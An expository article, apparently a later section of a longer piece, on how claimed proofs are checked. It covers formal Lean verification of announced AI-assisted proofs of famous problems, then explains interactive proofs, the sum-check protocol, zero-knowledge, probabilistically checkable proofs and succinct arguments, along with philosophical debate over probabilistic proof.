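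The announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said that the cynical explanation for it was false. If he had not released the proof, people would have had to decide how far to believe him. He did release it, and the checks do not depend on his honesty because their designers, like the auditors of Flyspeck, allowed for an author who is trying to cheat.

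Lean users had seen the need for this a year earlier. On Lean Zulip (2025), the community's forum, Violeta Hernández recalled a proposal for a blockchain of verified proofs, which other people had immediately found ways to cheat. In the same discussion, a contributor wanted comparator to be "battle-tested so it is ready when it is actually needed", which turned out to be eleven months later.

### When the paper and the formal proof differ

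OpenAI had announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations on 8 September, with a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. These equations describe the flow of fluids, and the Millennium Prize problem about them asks whether a smooth flow can break down. In OpenAI's result, an outside force acts on the fluid. Understanding AI says the result solves the Millennium problem, while ENTER.CO says it solves part of it. The official description of the problem allows an outside force in the versions where the answer is that flows can break down, so a result can meet its terms and still leave open whether a smooth flow can break down without such a force. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

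Unlike Alpöge, OpenAI had given its readers an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. But on 6 October a group led by the mathematician Anders Hansen reported that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the paper.

A paper's written proof can be wrong even when its theorem is true and a machine has checked a proof of it. Suppose a paper argues that the square of an odd number is odd because (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 1, which is odd. The expansion omits the term 4k, but the conclusion is true. The paper comes with a Lean file that proves the theorem correctly by another route, and Lean's kernel accepts that proof.

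The theorem was safe to use, even though the argument printed with it was unreliable. A reader who has heard that the result was checked in Lean may trust the paper's formula and infer from it that the square of an odd number is always one more than four times a perfect square. This is false for 3, because 9 is 4 × 2 + 1 and 2 is not a perfect square.

The kernel checks a formal proof against a formal statement. The paper is not part of its input, so mistakes in the paper can't affect the result. Hansen's finding therefore doesn't undermine the theorem, provided that OpenAI's formal statement expresses the theorem it announced. But the Lean proof is no reason to trust the reasoning in the 166-page paper, so anyone who wants to adapt that reasoning to another equation needs people to referee it in the traditional way.

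A mismatch between the formal statement and the paper's statement is worse, because then the formal proof may not support even the paper's conclusion. Buzzard reported mismatches of this kind in some of OpenAI's October papers.

The same limits will apply to anything people write about Alpöge's proof. He says he intends to understand the argument and "to write it properly". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft exposition, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The November certification covers neither text. Authors can make a paper easier to check against the code by linking each numbered step to a named lemma, as some Lean projects do. A person still has to judge whether each step matches its lemma, but that is a much smaller job than judging the whole proof at once.

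### Proofs that only people can check

Outsiders could not check the claimed solution of the Yang–Mills problem, announced on 26 October, because the people behind it withheld its 1,147 pages while a committee examined them. Solving the problem requires rigorously constructing the kind of quantum theory that physicists use for the forces inside atomic nuclei, and proving that the lightest particle in such a theory has a positive mass.

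Showing a long proof to a few experts first is often sensible, since they may find an error before hundreds of other people spend time on it. But in the meantime, anyone outside the committee could report only that someone claimed a solution and that experts were reading it. Even if the committee had approved the proof, outsiders would have had to take its word until it was published, whereas readers of the Kepler papers could at least see what the referees had seen.

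A rival proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared within hours of Alpöge's. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for twelve years. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* quotes Vakil as saying that no AI was involved. The manuscript is about 940 pages long and has no Lean version. Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems.

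Specialists could survey Masullo's manuscript within months, and he can answer their questions about it. Yet in late November, the proof that no one had read gave people far better grounds for asserting the Riemann Hypothesis than his manuscript did.

### What mathematicians say is missing

James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, said he was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He and Litt both pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge agrees. He wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" and that he felt guilty about releasing it without an explanation.

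Mathematicians have practical reasons for wanting a proof they can understand. Terence Tao had said in March that they prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, gave a similar reason in an interview quoted by International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, saying that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". The checkers have dealt with whether the proof is correct. Duede and Davey argue that running them gives people mathematical knowledge, but even if it does, it does not show them how those branches correspond.

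A stronger objection came from a group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics, which protested against presenting work of this kind as an advance for the discipline. Other researchers dismissed the protest as guild protectionism. Part of the complaint seems reasonable, since a theorem that nobody can explain has so far given mathematicians little beyond the result itself. But the complaint is about the purpose of mathematics and gives no reason to think the proof is wrong.

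The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each Millennium problem, still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 22 November. Its rules require that a solution be published in a qualifying outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept it. The waiting period gives readers time to find mistakes, which is less important for a proof that several independent programs have checked. The publication rule is a bigger obstacle, because a journal would presumably want a paper and nobody yet understands the proof well enough to write one.

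The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the result "an announcement of historic significance" and said he expected it would take time to understand. He also said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", and that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete. The institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize.

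## Interactive proofs: testing a stronger party by questioning it

The programs that checked Alpöge's proof had to process every step of it, but an interactive proof may not involve a written proof at all. The verifier asks the prover questions, choosing at least some of them at random, and decides from the answers whether to accept the claim. The cola test works this way, and the same method can test mathematical claims that the verifier could not settle alone.

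Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. László Babai introduced a closely related model the same year for different reasons, as Thaler (2023) recounts in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*. Babai called the verifier Arthur and the prover Merlin, after the king and his wizard. Merlin sees the result of each of Arthur's coin tosses at once, whereas the verifier in Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's model may keep its results hidden.

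### The definition and its error bounds

Suppose both parties have an input x, and the prover claims that f(x) = y for some fixed function f. They exchange messages, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier may toss coins, but it has to be fast, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. The prover may have unlimited computing power. The exchange is an interactive proof if it meets two conditions.

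- Completeness: for every x, if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: for every x and every strategy the prover might use, if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3.

The thirds are only a convention. If an honest prover always succeeds, as in the protocols below, the verifier can run the exchange 20 times and reject unless every run succeeds. The verifier then accepts a false claim with probability at most (1/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion.

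Soundness must hold for every input, and the only randomness is in the verifier's own coin tosses. It is therefore a much stronger guarantee than a good track record on random cases, because it applies however the case at hand arose.

Randomness and interaction achieve much less separately. If the verifier tossed no coins, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance as an ordinary certificate. Most complexity theorists believe that a verifier that tossed coins but asked no questions could check only the kinds of claims that already have ordinary certificates. Randomness can still save time, however. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B by picking a random vector x and comparing A(Bx) with Cx. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications, compared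 with a billion to multiply A and B by the schoolbook method.

### Two graphs and a hidden coin

Two graphs are isomorphic if relabeling the vertices of one can turn it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles are not isomorphic, because only the hexagon is in one piece, though both have six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has degree 2. In large graphs, the difference can be much harder to find. In 2015 Babai announced an algorithm far faster than any before it, but no known algorithm is fast in the sense defined above.

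A relabeling that turns one graph into another certifies that the two are isomorphic, but nobody knows of a short certificate of non-isomorphism that works for every pair. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found an interactive proof that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, relabels its vertices at random, and sends the shuffled copy to the prover, who has to say which graph it came from.

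When the graphs are not isomorphic, the copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can work out which. When they are isomorphic, every shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so any answer the prover gives has a one in two chance of being right. The chance of passing 20 rounds is then 1 in 1,048,576, as in the cola test. The cola tester also had to worry that one brand might be colder, but the verifier only has to shuffle properly and keep the coin secret, because it is mathematically certain that the copy then contains no clue to the coin.

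Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that any interactive proof with hidden coins can be replaced by one with public coins, though the verifier has to do some extra work. This is surprising, because a prover who could see the coin in the original proof for graphs would pass every round. The public-coin proof for graphs relies on counting. A graph with n vertices and no symmetries has n! different relabelings (n × (n − 1) × ⋯ × 1). Two such graphs produce 2 × n! graphs between them if they are not isomorphic, but only n! if they are. The verifier can test whether the collection has the larger size by asking random questions that the prover can see in full.

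### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised a protocol for a claim about a sum. The verifier has a polynomial in several variables, and the prover claims to know what its values add up to when each variable is 0 or 1. Thaler's example is

g(x, y, z) = 2x³ + xz + yz.

There are eight inputs. The four with x = 0 give 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the four with x = 1 give 2, 3, 2 and 4, so the total is 12. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The numbers here are too small for this to change them, but p also determines how many random values the verifier can choose from.

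1. The prover claims that the total is 12 and sends the polynomial 8X³ + 2X + 1. This is supposed to be what one gets by leaving x open, as X, and adding up g over the four choices of y and z. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 11, which the verifier confirms add up to 12. The verifier then picks a random number, say 2. The polynomial's value at 2 is 69, so the prover is now committed to the claim that g(2, y, z) adds up to 69 over the four choices of y and z.
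2. The prover sends 34 + Y, leaving y open and adding over z. The verifier checks that 34 + 35 = 69 and picks 3. The new claim is that g(2, 3, z) adds up to 37.
3. The prover sends 16 + 5Z. The verifier checks that 16 + 21 = 37 and picks 6. The last claim is that g(2, 3, 6) = 46.
4. The verifier works out g(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 itself, and accepts.

Each round replaces a claim about a sum with a claim about a sum half as long, until only one value is left. With three variables this isn't worth the effort, because the verifier could easily add the eight terms directly. With 100 variables the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and evaluates the polynomial only once.

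Suppose the prover claims that the total is 13. It can't send 8X³ + 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, so it has to send a different polynomial. The verifier rejects any polynomial of degree higher than 3, because g contains no power of x above x³. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree in at most three places, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 3 and so has at most three zeros. The verifier picks one of p values at random, so the chance that the false polynomial agrees with the true one there is at most 3/p.

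If the verifier picks any other value, the prover has to defend another false claim. Suppose the prover sent 8X³ + 3X + 1, whose values 1 and 12 add up to 13. At 2 this polynomial gives 71, but the true sum is 69. The prover can send 35 + Y in the second round, because 35 + 36 = 71, but at 3 this gives 38 instead of 37. It can then send 16 + 6Z, because 16 + 22 = 38, but at 6 this gives 52. The verifier computes g(2, 3, 6), gets 46, and rejects.

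The polynomials in the second and third rounds can have degree at most 1, so each of these rounds adds at most 1/p to the prover's chances. Overall, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 5/p. Thaler says that practical systems often use fields with at least 2¹²⁸ elements. With a prime of that size, the bound is below 1 in 10³⁷.

The method depends on the prover sending each polynomial before it knows the next random number. A prover that knew the verifier would pick 2 could claim 13 and send 8X³ − X² + 4X + 1. The values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 12, which add up to 13 as required, and the value at 2 is 69, which is the true sum. From then on the prover could answer honestly and pass every check.

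### From logic to polynomials

Questions in logic can be turned into sums of polynomials over zeros and ones, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These expressions give the right truth values when the variables are zeros and ones. The formula "(x or y) and not z" becomes (x + y − xy)(1 − z). Its sum over all eight combinations of x, y and z is 3, the number of combinations that make the formula true. So claiming that a formula can never be true amounts to claiming that its polynomial adds up to 0, as long as p is larger than the number of combinations. Otherwise a count that is a multiple of p would also give 0.

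Heule and his colleagues proved a claim of this kind about Pythagorean triples, that no coloring satisfies all 18,944 clauses. Each clause has three parts, and there are at most 7,825 variables. By Thaler's formulas, the prover in a sum-check would send at most about 65,000 numbers. Each would have some 2,400 digits, because p has to exceed the number of colorings, so the whole exchange would take around 60 megabytes, compared with 200 terabytes for the written proof. Nobody does it this way because the prover, in the standard version, has to add up the polynomial over all the colorings, while the SAT solvers' deductions let them skip nearly all of them.

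Counting the ways to make a formula true is already thought to be harder than any problem with ordinary certificates. Adi Shamir went further and showed that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. His paper and the one by Lund and his colleagues both came out in 1992.

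A typical PSPACE problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of a given length. The player can do so if there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move such that, for every reply, and so on until the player wins. A written strategy would have to cover every sequence of replies, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game. To turn the statement into arithmetic, one multiplies the values for the possible replies at each "for every" and combines the values for the possible moves at each "there is," using the rule for "or." Each step can double the degree of the polynomial, and a high degree would leave too many values at which a cheating prover could escape detection. Shamir found a way to keep the degree low.

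The converse is easier to prove. Given enough time, a computer with modest memory can go through every possible exchange between the two parties, reusing the same memory, and find the prover's best strategy and its exact chance of success. So every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. Together, the two results give IP = PSPACE.

The result sets an exact limit on the claims a fast verifier can check by questioning a prover. Some of these claims might take exponential time to settle without a prover, yet the verifier can test them safely however powerful the prover is. A prover with more power than PSPACE requires could not prove anything more to the verifier. Complexity theorists believe the verifier can check far more with a prover than it could solve alone, though nobody has proved that a fast computer working alone could not solve every problem in PSPACE.

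This method requires someone to write out the whole computation exactly. The verifier needs to know the polynomial's degree in each variable and its exact value at one random point. At the point (2, 3, 6), the polynomial for "(x or y) and not z" is (2 + 3 − 2×3)(1 − 6) = 5. This has no meaning as a truth value, and the verifier can compute it only because it has the formula. The method fails with human judges because a person's judgment of whether something is true has no formula to evaluate, and nobody can say what that judgment would be at 6. As with a formal proof, a person still has to confirm that the formula expresses the intended question.

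### Whether a proof can have a known chance of error

An interactive proof can let a false claim through, so a skeptic might say it isn't a proof at all. Philosophers had this argument about a simpler case, Michael Rabin's 1980 test for prime numbers. For any composite number n above 4, at least three quarters of the numbers below n are witnesses, meaning that a quick calculation with any one of them shows that n is composite. A prime has no witnesses. The test does the calculation with numbers picked at random. If 20 picks turn up no witness, either n is prime or something with a chance of less than one in a trillion has happened.

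Mathematicians use such numbers in cryptography but don't accept the test as proof that the numbers are prime. In a 1997 article, the philosopher Don Fallis wrote that "mathematicians do not have good grounds for their rejection of probabilistic methods," a line Hamami quotes in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*. Fallis meant grounds related to knowledge, and he allowed that mathematicians may have other grounds, such as taste.

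Reliability doesn't separate the two kinds of proof. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, compares Rabin's test with trial division, which means trying to divide n by every number up to its square root. If n has 100 digits, that takes up to 10⁵⁰ divisions, any of which might go wrong, while each round of Rabin's test takes a few hundred multiplications. The small risk that Rabin's test gives a wrong answer by chance can easily be less than the risk of an arithmetic error in trial division. A fast deterministic test now exists, but as Fallis points out, mathematicians still count trial division as a proof, so they cannot be going by reliability.

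They also don't insist that a proof be complete. In 1931 Gödel published only a sketch of the proof of his second incompleteness theorem, and a full proof did not appear until 1939. In the mailing-list post *Probabilistic proofs*, Fallis conceded that high certainty alone does not make a method a proof. He said one must also argue that conventional proofs have no other benefit for knowledge that the probabilistic method lacks. He thought they had none, and in *more on probabilistic proofs* he was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics* should publish results confirmed by probabilistic methods.

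Hamami objects that random testing cannot give a mathematician knowledge that n is prime. Suppose she did know it because 20 random numbers turned out not to be witnesses. Since primes have no witnesses, she could deduce that the next number she draws will not be one either. She would then know the result of a lottery before the draw, from the odds alone, and most philosophers deny that this is possible. Someone with one ticket in a million can be nearly certain of losing, yet it seems wrong for her to say flatly that she has lost.

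This is a reason not to say flatly "n is prime" after such a test, but it is no reason to think that someone who says so is more likely to be wrong than someone who has done 10⁵⁰ divisions. The person who ran the test could also report how many rounds she ran and let readers judge the odds, although she would then be reporting on a test as well as on a number. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, makes a related point about mathematicians who call n "a probable prime." Having passed a test is part of a number's history, like having been written in red ink, and is not one of its mathematical properties.

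### Easwaran's answer: transferability

Easwaran accepts Fallis's arguments for the sake of discussion and looks for the missing benefit in what a proof does for people other than its author. A proof is transferable if an expert reader can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without needing to know how the author arrived at them or to trust the author. Easwaran took the term from Rabin, who had suggested at a 2005 meeting that probabilistic proofs lack this property.

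An author who has run Rabin's test can publish the numbers he picked along with every calculation. The reader can confirm the calculations but not that he picked the numbers at random. For example, suppose he tests 65, which is 5 × 13. To see whether b is a witness, he squares b up to five times, each time keeping the remainder after division by 65. If b is 1, or if b or any of the remainders is 64, b is not a witness. 8² is 64, and 18², 47² and 57² all leave a remainder of 64. He could therefore report that he had tried 8, 18, 47 and 57 and found no witness, and every line of his report would be correct. If he had drawn four numbers at random, the chance of missing every witness would have been less than 1 in 256, but he may have chosen these four because they are not witnesses.

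Easwaran considers having everyone use the same published list of random-looking numbers, such as blocks of digits from π, so that an author can't choose numbers that let a composite n pass the test. But if the author's theorem needs only some prime from a large set, the author can still search the set for a composite number that passes with that list.

Jackson (2009) replies in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that readers can run the test themselves. An author who reports that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime should say that Rabin's test will confirm it, and each reader can then draw her own random numbers until she is satisfied. The author's own run of the test is a historical detail, like a remark that he first proved a lemma another way, and no one expects readers to verify that. Easwaran had anticipated this reply and objected that the reader would carry out different steps, so the same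 proof would not have passed from one person to the other. Jackson answers that readers of ordinary proofs also carry out different steps. If a paper says that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader will cross-multiply and another will compare decimals.

Jackson seems to be right that nothing important depends on readers taking identical steps. But his reply changes what the author contributes, because a reader who reruns the test would be just as well off if the author had only suggested that n might be prime. Easwaran doubts that mathematicians should insist on transferability. Other sciences manage with experiments that readers can repeat, and he thinks mathematicians may be giving up a lot of knowledge to improve its quality slightly. The benefit of transferability is also purely social, since a mathematician working alone would have no use for a transferable proof.

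The post *Deductive proofs* (2012) connects transferability with the idea that a deductive proof has a "built-in opponent," a doubter whose objections the author has to meet in advance. In an interactive proof the doubter is present, and the prover answers only the questions she happens to ask, though other doubters would have asked different ones.

### Transcripts that convince no one else

Easwaran's point about primality tests applies more strongly to interactive proofs. Anyone with a computer can rerun Rabin's test, but repeating an interactive proof requires the prover, who may be expensive, unwilling or gone. Others usually have only a transcript and the verifier's word.

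A transcript may not convince a third party even if the claim is true and everyone behaved honestly. In the graph protocol, the verifier knows the right answer to each question before asking it, so it could write a perfect transcript alone by tossing coins, shuffling graphs and filling in the answers. It could do this even if the two graphs were isomorphic and the claim was false. A colleague who sees 20 shuffled graphs with 20 correct answers cannot tell whether a prover was involved.

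This is a consequence of a property that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had wanted. An interactive proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. To make this precise, they required that the verifier could have produced the same sort of transcript without the prover's help. Whatever it can learn from the conversation, it could then have worked out alone. (The graph protocol has this property only if the verifier follows the rules. A dishonest verifier could send some third graph and learn from the prover which of the two it matches. The usual remedy is to make the verifier first show that it knows how the graph was made.)

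Thaler gives the example of Alice, who wants to convince Bob that she knows a password. If she told him the password, he could pose as her. A zero-knowledge proof convinces him but gives him nothing he could use to convince anyone else. That protects Alice, but it also means that Bob cannot vouch for her by showing the transcript. He can only say that he chose his questions at random and she answered them all, and his listener has to trust him.

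The sum-check protocol is not zero-knowledge by itself (ZKProof, 2020). In the example, the prover's first polynomial reveals that the inputs with x = 0 contribute 1 to the total and those with x = 1 contribute 11. Cryptographers can hide such details by combining the protocol with commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) describes a version that hides them without any cryptographic assumption, in which the prover first supplies a long string for the verifier to sample.

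But a sum-check transcript is easy to forge even without these additions. The prover who knew in advance that the verifier would pick 2 leaves a transcript in which the claimed total is 13, the random numbers are 2, 3 and 6, and every check succeeds. Even someone without the prover's computing power can forge one by choosing the random numbers first, evaluating g at the point they define, and working backward through the rounds. This produces a passing transcript for almost any total. The protocol's coins are public in Babai's sense, since the prover sees each random number as soon as the verifier picks it. A later reader still can't rely on the transcript, because it doesn't show whether the prover sent each polynomial before learning that round's random number.

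### Public randomness and its limits

One remedy, Jackson's, is to let doubtful readers question the prover themselves. If the prover cooperates, each reader gets the same grounds for believing the claim as the verifier had. If the prover were a powerful AI system, the company running it would have to answer anyone who asked.

Another is to have several people who distrust one another choose the random numbers instead of the verifier. After the prover has published its polynomial, each person could write a number in a sealed envelope. They then open the envelopes and add the numbers modulo p. If even one of them chose at random and didn't reveal the number early, the total is random too. The envelopes prevent the last person to announce a number from steering the result. Anyone who chose at random and kept the number secret can vouch for the outcome without trusting the others. Readers who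 weren't there have to trust at least one contributor, and they need a reliable record of the order of events. The simple graph protocol depends on a secret coin, so it can't be run this way, but Goldwasser and Sipser's version can.

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to do without other people to supply the random numbers. The prover computes each number from its own messages so far, using a hash function, a fixed procedure that scrambles any text into a number that looks random. Changing the polynomial changes the number, so the prover can't learn the number before choosing a polynomial to fit it. The exchange becomes a file that the prover can write alone and anyone can check later by recomputing the hashes.

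The same trick addresses much of Easwaran's worry about published lists. If the author has to derive the numbers for Rabin's test from a hash of n, each candidate for n has its own list. The author can still search for a composite number that passes, but with 64 rounds he should expect to try more than 10³⁸ candidates.

In the original sum-check, a prover with unlimited power gets one attempt and succeeds with probability at most 5/p. With a hash function, the prover can privately try one false polynomial after another until one passes, so the guarantee holds only if the prover's computing power is limited. Computer scientists call such a protocol an argument, to distinguish it from a proof. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that the hash function has no pattern a prover could exploit, which no one has proved for the functions in use. A person who vouches for a result based on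 such a file no longer has to ask anyone to trust her coin tosses, but she has to defend both assumptions.

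## Probabilistically checkable proofs and proofs that a computation was run correctly

Reading a random sample of lines is a poor way to check an ordinary proof that is too long to read in full. Suppose a proof has a million lines and one of them is wrong. Someone who reads 1,000 random lines has a 0.1 percent chance of finding the error, and would have to read half the proof for an even chance. Yet one wrong line is enough to invalidate the proof. A single unjustified clause in the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples could have invalidated it even if every later step followed correctly.

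Pollsters can use small samples because they measure something spread across the whole population. Sampling can work for proofs too, but only after someone rewrites the proof so that any mistake affects a large part of the text.

### The PCP theorem

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a proof in this rewritten form. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra, and then Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, showed that every claim with an ordinary certificate has one. According to their PCP theorem, there is a fixed number q such that, for a claim and certificate of total length n:

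- The PCP is at most as long as some fixed power of n.
- The verifier tosses a number of coins proportional to the logarithm of n and reads only q bits of the PCP.
- If the claim is true, some PCP makes the verifier accept every time.
- If the claim is false, the verifier rejects at least half the time, whatever text the prover supplies.

The number q is the same for a proof of three lines and a proof of 17 million lines. Forty independent checks read 40q bits, and a false claim passes all of them with probability at most (1/2)⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The verifier needs few coin tosses because it uses them only to choose where to look, and 20 tosses are enough to choose one line out of a million.

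The theorem applies to mathematics because the claim "this statement has a formal proof of at most n steps" has an ordinary certificate, the proof itself. It doesn't help with the specification, which a person still has to read in full.

### The linearity test

The simplest way to spread an error uses arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. A three-bit message, such as 101, has a table with one entry for each of the eight three-bit strings x. Each entry is the sum of the message's bits in the positions where x has a 1. For the message 101, the entry at x = 110 is 1 + 0 = 1, and the entry at x = 101 is 1 + 1 = 0. Changing the message to 100 changes the entries where the last digit of x is 1, which are four of the eight. Any two different messages of the same length, however long, have tables that differ in exactly half their entries.

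But a dishonest prover can supply a table that encodes no message. A table encodes a message exactly when it is linear, meaning that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y, where x and y are added digit by digit. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proposed testing this by picking x and y at random and checking the equation for that pair, which takes three lookups.

For example, let f be 0 at 00, 01 and 10, and 1 at 11. If the verifier picks 01 and 10, their entries add up to 0, but the entry at their sum, 11, is 1, so the table fails. Six of the 16 possible picks make it fail. In general, if a table differs from every linear table in at least a fraction δ of its entries, each test fails with probability at least δ. A table that differs from every linear one in at least 10 percent of its entries therefore passes 100 tests with a probability of at most about 1 in 38,000.

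For any z, each x gives an estimate, f(x) + f(x + z), of what the entry at z should be. If the test rarely fails, nearly all the estimates for each z agree. The most common estimates then form a linear table that matches f almost everywhere, so a table far from every linear one must fail the test often.

A table with one wrong entry in a million will nearly always pass, but a single error is harmless here because the verifier can pick a random x and use f(x) + f(x + z) instead of relying on the entry at z. If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, this gives the right answer at least 98 percent of the time, even if the prover put the errors where it expected the verifier to look.

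### From linear tables to a whole proof

To apply this to a proof, one writes the task of checking it as a long list of equations between bits. For example, "c is true exactly when a and b are both true" becomes c = ab. The prover claims to know bits that satisfy every equation and supplies two tables, one encoding the bits and the other encoding all the products of two bits. The verifier runs the linearity test on both tables and then checks that the products match the bits. With bits a and b, for instance, it can look up a and a + b in the table of bits, multiply them, and check that the result equals the entry for aa + ab in the table of products.

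Finally, the verifier tosses a coin for each equation and adds up the equations whose coins come up heads. Suppose the prover's bits break one equation out of a million. Random reading would almost certainly miss this fault. But whatever the other coins show, the total is right if the broken equation is left out and wrong if it is included, so the verifier detects the fault with probability 1/2. The total is a sum of bits and products of bits, so the verifier can get it from the two tables with a few lookups.

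These tables are extremely long. With only 100 bits there are 10,000 products, and the second table has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Arora and his colleagues therefore used polynomials for most of the construction, as in the sum-check protocol. Polynomials also spread errors and take up much less space, but the verifier has to read more bits. Checking those bits is itself a small computation, and the prover can supply a PCP for it too. After this step, the remaining calculation is small enough that its tables are short enough to use.

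### Kilian's and Micali's short arguments

A PCP works only if the prover fixes all of it before learning which positions the verifier will read. Otherwise, if the verifier asks for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), the prover can answer 0, 1 and 1 and pass the linearity test without having a table of f. The verifier could prevent this by asking for the whole PCP in advance, but it would then have to receive and store a text longer than the original proof.

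Joe Kilian solved this problem in 1992 with a hash tree, which Ralph Merkle had invented. The prover cuts the PCP into blocks and computes a short fingerprint of each with a hash function, typically 256 bits long. It hashes these fingerprints in pairs, repeats this with the results until one fingerprint is left, and sends that one, the root, to the verifier. When the verifier asks for a block, the prover sends it together with the neighboring fingerprint at each level of the tree, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. With a trillion blocks, the path has 40 levels, so the neighboring fingerprints take up 1,280 bytes.

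To swap a block after sending the root, the prover would need to find a collision, two different texts with the same fingerprint. Collisions must exist, because there are more texts than fingerprints, but Kilian assumed that nobody with a feasible amount of computing power can find one. Because Kilian's protocol relies on this assumption, which the PCP theorem does not need, computer scientists call the protocol an argument rather than a proof.

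In 1994 Silvio Micali removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. The prover itself uses a hash function, as Fiat and Shamir had done, to compute from the root which positions to open, and publishes a short file that anyone can check. Cryptographers call such a file a SNARG, for succinct non-interactive argument. It is a SNARK if passing the check also shows that the prover knows a certificate, not just that one exists.

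As with any use of Fiat and Shamir's method, the prover can retry in private, and ordinary computers can make a trillion attempts. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that an error of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, is small enough when the verifier sees each attempt, but that cheating should take about 2¹²⁸ units of work when the prover can retry offline.

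Most of the practical systems they describe use a relative of the PCP in which the prover sends several long messages and the verifier reads a few bits of each. The prover still has to do considerable computation. In their tests, Flock, one of the fastest such systems, took 19.8 seconds on one processor core to prove about a million steps of a hash calculation.

### Doubts about the assumptions in 2026

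On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed about 25 years earlier. The hypothesis is that, for the hardest lists of three-part clauses, the time needed to determine whether all the clauses can be true at once grows exponentially with the number of variables. The proof about Pythagorean triples used clauses of this kind.

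Both companies published Lean versions, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean version confirms a slightly weaker time bound than the one in its paper, but still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) says that Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organize an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. The review was still going on in early December.

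A faster method for such clauses matters to cryptography because one can write the search for a collision as a list of clauses. But the theorem is only about how the time grows with the number of variables, so a method that is faster in this sense may still be slower than trial and error on a particular hash function. Suppose the list for a real hash function has 50,000 variables. Even a method that needed only 2^(n/100) steps for n variables would take 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, while finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸.

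The same caution applies to factoring. In *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, Rousseau (2026) used part of the new method to show that for every k, a program that uses no randomness can find the smallest prime factor of an n-bit number within Cₖ·2^(n/k) steps. The Lean statement is only 13 lines long, but it leaves the constants Cₖ open. Randomized methods also already had better bounds, so the result does not by itself threaten encryption.

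Elliptic curves are a more direct concern, because many of the shortest SNARKs use them for commitments instead of hash trees. These systems rely on the difficulty of a problem that Epoch AI's *The Elliptic-Curve Discrete Logarithm Problem (ECDLP)* describes: given points P and Q = nP on the curve, find n. In some of these systems, a prover who could solve this problem could open one commitment to two different values and so get a false claim accepted.

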